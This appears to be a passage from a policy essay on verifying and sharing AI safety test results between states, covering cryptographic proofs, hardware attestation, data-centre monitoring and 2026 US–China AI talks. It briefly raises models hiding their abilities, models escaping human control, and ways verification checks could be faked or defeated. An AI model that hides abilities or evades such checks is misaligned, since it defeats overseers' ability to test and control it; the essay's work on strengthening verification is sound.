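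An evaluation is a more realistic use, because only the test needs proofs. One attempt at The Last Ones can use 100 million tokens. At FlashProve's published speed, proving all of them would take one H100 about 10.5 days and produce about 1.8 terabytes of proofs. Checking the proofs would take one processor another 19 days. The true figures would be higher, since an agent's requests are far longer than 1,024 tokens, but an institute could spread the work over many chips.

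The foreign verifier could also check a random sample of requests after the institute commits to the full transcript. If the institute faked 1% of all requests, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one fake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Proving those 300 would take under an hour at the published speed. Sampling works well if the institute swapped in a different model for a noticeable part of the test, but it is nearly useless if the institute altered only the reply at step 17 that would have led to step 18.

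Anthropic presents FlashProve as intermediate progress. Pogorelec cautions that the system exists as a paper, a formally verified protocol and working code, and that the team does not promise that all three match. Specialists would have to compare the three by hand before a government relied on the system. The proof also covers only the model's replies, so the scoring, the number of attempts and the choice of what to report all need separate evidence.

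### Protected hardware and monitored data centres

Some processors contain a sealed area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The hardware can sign statements about what it ran there, a process called attestation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) sets out a typical sequence. At startup, the sealed area hashes the model's weights and signs the hash. It signs a commitment to the inputs before the computation, then signs a statement afterwards that ties the output to that model, those inputs and the system prompt. The verifier supplies a fresh random number each time so that nobody can pass off an old signature as new.

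This takes far less computing than a cryptographic proof, and the trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in *Double Blind Evals* used this kind of hardware. Routine use is further off. Ansari found no major provider that offered a certificate binding each output to its input, weights and hardware, and again estimated that this would take five to ten years.

Ristea and Mavroudis note a deeper limitation, that attestation does not protect against a provider who controls the whole attestation system. This may be tolerable between companies, but between states, one side usually has some authority over the firm that makes the chips and holds the keys. A Chinese institute would have to trust an American chipmaker, and an American institute that received results from Huawei hardware would have to trust Huawei. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, many of them already on the market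 in some form, and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five, and was more pessimistic about the other two.

Monitoring equipment outside the chips avoids some of this dependence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps record the traffic between machines in a data centre. The operator commits to the records, and the verifier picks a random sample. A facility with no outside connection then evaluates the sample, so the verifier learns little beyond whether the records fit the declared model. Cryptographic proofs could replace that facility if they mature.

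Work on this has reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by the firm Amodo, reports that Amodo is building a system with network taps and repeat runs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed at another firm, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo sells this kind of engineering and so has a commercial reason to be optimistic. The adversarial team's results will be better evidence than Amodo's own forecasts.

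Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules about computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but not today. Their scheme needs special-purpose hardware in the data centres and one further centre that both sides have inspected and trust. The forecast deserves some weight because they assumed unfavourable conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and military use of AI. But the forecast covers only whether a state could confirm what its rival's machines ran. The state would still have to judge whether the rival's testers had tried hard enough.

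### What level 5 would take

Recognition requires more trust than any other level because the accepting government relies on a partner's tests instead of running its own. Proofs and protected hardware could eventually let it verify which model the partner tested and what the model replied. They can't show whether the partner is skilled at testing, and they help little if a model hides its abilities. Allies can build trust in each other's testing through years of parallel tests and shared datasets. Rivals would need either the same kind of record or more access to each other's institutes than either has offered.

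Reciprocity is optional in principle. A small country could accept British results without offering any of its own, much as Cyprus accepts security certificates without issuing any. Countries with their own institutes will probably want their results to count abroad, but differences in their laws will make an even exchange difficult. The EU has duties that a British report could count towards, while Britain has almost nothing to offer in return except access to AISI's expertise.

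A government can easily revoke its recognition of foreign tests, but by then its own testers may have left, and it cannot recall the weights of an open model that it approved based on a foreign test. Under the safest arrangement, the government would therefore keep a national team to repeat a share of the foreign tests every year, and each acceptance would lapse when the developer changed the model. Governments could also follow the chemicals rule and accept the data while judging the danger for themselves. These measures would reduce the savings that made recognition attractive, but that seems worth accepting for a technology that changes this fast.

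On present evidence, allies could try level 5 for narrow, well-understood tests once they have laws to attach it to, but rivals should not try it for findings that a model is safe. Rivals could do more with findings of danger, because others can check the transcript of a successful attack. Two rivals could agree to treat a report of such an attack as sufficient reason to act, for instance by restricting the model until they had run their own test. They would have to insist on the transcript, since either side might otherwise raise false alarms about the other's best products. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026. Such a system could carry these warnings without either country having to accept the other's assurance that a model is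 safe.

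## May–December 2026: The United States and China discuss AI testing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks devoted to AI and, according to Bucknall and colleagues, planned to hold more. The two governments took up the subject again in 2026, when President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in just over six months. By 5 December 2026, they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not announced any joint test. The clearest official statement about comparing test methods was one sentence in a speech by the American Treasury Secretary.

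### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Shortly before the visit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

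The United States and China agreed after the summit to establish a governmental dialogue on AI, according to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, while DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

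On the weekend of 19–20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington, and they discussed both trade and AI. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The state broadcaster CCTV reported that China's Commerce Ministry regarded this as the first dialogue on AI between the two sides, a description that leaves out the earlier Geneva talks.

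Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening. China's State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
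|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

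The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for all AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The State Council kept to the usual term, as did the state news agency in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026). The two governments' passages otherwise nearly match, which suggests that they negotiated the wording closely, and neither passage mentions testing.

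The incident channel attracted more attention than the dialogue, and some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

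### Different plans for November

China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026), but its officials said little about the arrangements. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told him to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, "When will the China–US AI dialogue first meet?").

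A better guide to Chinese thinking is Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue will discuss in November"), from a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian expected three:

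- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if it fails to do so;
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI, and other countries a voice.

The first of these, a shared scale of risk, would help testers most, because the Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. American and Chinese testers could use the scale to say what they think a result means, even if they never ran a test together.

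The United States raised testing methods more directly on 10 November, when Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes this from his prepared remarks. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

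Bessent's statement was notable for an American cabinet member, given that CAISI describes its work in the Network as a way to "counter authoritarian influence". But he was describing an expectation in a speech, and Xinhua's reports on the September and November summits do not mention testing. Chinese negotiators may have agreed to the exchange in private, or Bessent may have been announcing what he hoped to get.

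### Shenzhen, 19 November

Both governments had been discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

Trump told APEC leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's security risks and to keep the technology under human control. It also reports that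 Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presents the two leaders' positions as contrasting approaches to governing AI.

Trump and Xi are closer on testing than they sound. Trump objected to global regulation, but two governments can compare test methods without regulating anyone. Xi asked for coordination but did not name any rule he wanted the United States to accept.

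The next day Bessent said the important result was the leaders' agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would extend a November 2024 agreement that humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account includes only Xi's general remark about human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, which appears in neither Bessent's nor Xinhua's account. Such an agreement would have been the main AI news of the summit, so its absence from both is a good reason to doubt it.

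### Did the dialogue meet?

On 17 November, EconoTimes still expected the United States and China to hold their AI talks that month. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") still listed the next session for November. By 5 December, neither government seems to have announced that a session had taken place or published anything from one.

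Officials may have met quietly. They could also count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Or the session may have been delayed. Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives both sides another chance to announce something.

On the five levels, the results of these seven months come out low.

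| Item | Source of the claim | Position on 5 December | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | Talks in September, no announced session since | Below 1 |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Agreed, with no published rules | None |
| Exchange of best practices for testing | Bessent | Expected | 1, if it happens |
| Shared grading of risks | Yuyuan Tantian | Suggested | 1, if they publish it |
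| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent | Agreed, according to him | None |

The incident channel has no level because it would carry warnings, not test methods, although testers could use it to report a dangerous finding.

A closed-door exchange of best practices would also be weaker than publishing methods. CAISI's draft guidance has been online since January 2026, and any Chinese institute can read it. A meeting would add the chance to ask questions, such as why a tester chose one token limit over another, and to hear about unwritten practices. Outsiders would learn none of this, so they could not judge whether either side had been frank.

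### Why some kinds of work are easier to share

In April 2025, before any of these talks had happened, Bucknall and colleagues considered how far each of four areas of technical AI safety work would expose a country to the four dangers they see in working with a rival, which include leaked secrets and sabotage. They judged that researching verification methods and writing common protocols would be easier to share than work on infrastructure and evaluations.

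Verification research is well suited to cooperation because it mostly checks facts that someone already claims to know. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not help anyone train a better model. The partners can also agree in advance on what a check may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, observation aircraft carried only certified sensors with a set resolution.

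The research still carries some risk. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may notice how the building is guarded, and a partner who helps to design a checking tool could hide a flaw that later lets them fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also see a benefit in rivals doing this work together, because a country is more likely to accept a checking method it helped to design.

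Protocols are written rules and good practices. Writing them mostly means recording what the participants already know, and it doesn't require access to anyone's model. The main danger with protocols is political, since governments and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests. The paper mentions Chinese firms and officials who pushed standards that suited them through the International Telecommunication Union, but it treats such abuse as the exception and notes that the most influential bodies still work well.

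One protocol on their list is a shared definition of an AI incident, with rules on which incidents to report, to whom and with what information. The September channel has no such protocol. By their reasoning, one would have been among the safer things for the two governments to negotiate, and Yuyuan Tantian's list suggests that the Chinese side was interested.

Infrastructure is harder to cooperate on because it can serve so many purposes. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train a harmful system, and a country that builds on its existing facilities has to show them to its partner. But sharing a cluster would make it easier for each side to notice if the other suddenly made rapid progress on it.

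The paper ranks evaluations poorly, mainly because of elicitation techniques and secret subjects such as cyberattacks. But writing test questions together "seems to confer limited risk", and research on test reliability, such as how to tell whether a model has already seen the questions, also looks fairly safe.

The ranking rests on the judgement of its 22 or so authors, who did not measure any of these risks. They also left the benefits of cooperation for later work. This omission matters to negotiators, since a subject may be easy to share because neither side has much to learn from it.

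### "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He expects each country to act on AI risks when it believes its own security requires it, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel" and bases his proposals on it. Most of what he proposes belongs at level 1, and the approach does not involve parallel tests, despite its name.

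On this view, talks can help both countries improve their safety work, above all by letting them share ways to test for new dangers, such as a model's ability to discover novel pathogens or escape human control. Each government can also learn what the other is doing. A government that knows nothing about its rival's tests will assume there are none, and may then cut its own to keep up.

Sheehan wants the talks to build each side's confidence that the other understands the risks, without requiring either to trust the other's intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans cannot take their word for it, but he thinks conversation often shows whether people have thought hard about a problem and worked on it.

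This is a sensible use of the distinction between competence and honesty. An engineer who can explain why an AI grader missed half of the bad answers has almost certainly read the transcripts. But that explanation shows less about what a government is doing than Sheehan implies, since a country could send its best people to the talks and ignore their advice at home. He partly concedes this when he says that understanding does not guarantee action.

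The exchange would go both ways. Sheehan describes technical research on frontier safety as newer in China, but China has four years of experience with requiring companies to register and test their models, and with technical standards that industry, academics and officials write together. He would not copy the system, parts of which exist to control what people can say, but he thinks American officials could learn from how it works day to day. They may need to if Congress passes one of the bills that would require testing.

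Another advantage of Sheehan's plan is that a president who opposes "globalist" regulation could accept it, because it creates no regulator and imposes no duties. Sheehan admits that the plan may not be enough if the technology develops badly, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

Two other proposals would turn the dialogue into obligations, and so would run into Trump's objections much sooner than Sheehan's would. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system. Yuyuan Tantian's plan for incident reports includes consequences for a side that fails to file them. Yuyuan Tantian also passes on a suggestion from Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that his state could act first while Washington moves slowly. California could discuss its own law with Chinese regulators, but it could not offer them the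 classified knowledge that makes national testing institutes valuable.

### Leaked capabilities

Critics of cooperation worry most that a rival will learn from a test how to build what it tests for. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen show why Washington takes this worry seriously. He said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Anyone who believes that will see any help to Chinese developers as harmful to American security.

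Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can come close to creating it. He would share a technique that improved safety far more than capability, such as one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If even that seemed too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach without sharing techniques.

His percentages are only illustrative, and nobody could calculate them for a real technique. The harder problem is that the 2% might differ between the two countries. If China learns an elicitation method that American developers have used for a year, the American developers gain nothing, but Chinese developers may gain a good deal.

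Sheehan also replies that the lead may not last. Chinese researchers have achieved a lot with far less computing power, and the next advance in testing could come from them. There is some precedent. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI around the world. Bucknall and colleagues cite this work, but they also say that such ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry, so both camps can use the example.

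The objection seems right about elicitation for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the two governments should probably share nothing there. It is a weak objection to sharing rules for logging, version numbers and margins of error, which CAISI has already made public.

### Talks as a bargaining chip

A second worry is that Beijing will offer cooperation on safety in return for advanced chips. The format of the talks makes this easy, since Bessent and He discussed AI alongside tariffs. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the leaders left open.

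Sheehan argues that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only chips, because safety work takes sustained effort and a government that does it as a concession will do it badly.

There is little sign so far that China has gained access to chips in exchange for safety talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best that China could buy, and that China was ordering few of them. Xi raised AI risks with Trump despite the lack of concessions on chips.

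The danger may be greater in the other direction. China could suspend the talks to protest the next chip rule, or American export rules could restrict the testing work itself. Bucknall and colleagues mention that researchers who work with foreigners must check the Commerce Control List, which includes some encryption software. Tools for fingerprinting or proving test results rely on cryptography, so lawyers would need to review them before anyone took them to Beijing. Around 1980, export controls similarly ended an agreed plan for an American seismic station near Moscow.

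### Accusations of copying

If Chinese companies are stealing American AI on an industrial scale, as the Kratsios memo alleges, critics can fairly raise the more basic question of why the United States should give Chinese experts a closer look at it.

The strength of this objection depends on the level of cooperation. A common way to copy a model is to collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them, which requires access to the original. Exchanging test methods doesn't provide that access, and comparing results on an old open-weight model adds none, because anyone can already download it. A joint test of a closed American model would provide access, perhaps with the safeguards off, but the accusations alone probably rule out such a test for now.

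Copying may even strengthen the case for the lower levels of cooperation. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its abilities without its safeguards. If American officials believe Chinese models are gaining dangerous abilities this way, they have more reason to want Chinese developers to test for those abilities.

A better version of the objection is that a government that tolerates theft might also lie about its test results. Sheehan's answer is that the talks do not depend on trust. That is true of an exchange of methods, which each side can try out for itself, but not when one side has to rely on a result it cannot repeat.

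### Should rivals follow the ranking step by step?

The ranking by Bucknall and colleagues matches the lower end of the five-level scale. Protocols are the safest work to share and belong mostly at level 1, as would Bessent's exchange of best practices.

At the higher levels, the two orders differ. Verification research ranks as easy, but its results matter most at level 5, when a government has to rely on tests it did not run. Harack and colleagues thought that checks on data centres would take about five years of serious effort, so rivals who wait until they need such checks will start too late. The ranking covers research, and designing an inspection method together reveals much less than letting inspectors in.

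The ranking does not separate levels 2, 3 and 4, because all three count as evaluation. The details in the paper support a different order from the numbering. Jointly writing a set of harmless questions (level 4) exposes less than jointly testing a closed model (level 3) or letting the other side observe a cyberattack test (level 2), where the visitor could learn the host's best techniques. Rivals would do better to choose harmless subjects and open models before deciding how closely to work together.

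Ordering the levels of cooperation by risk has another drawback. If Kydd is right that trust grows only through steps a dishonest government would avoid, two countries could exchange best practices for years and learn only about each other's technical skill. A government would give far better evidence of its honesty by promptly reporting that a model from one of its own companies had escaped control, since a government with something to hide would be tempted to stay silent. The incident channel could therefore build more trust than the exchange of test methods, if the two governments agree on what they have to report.
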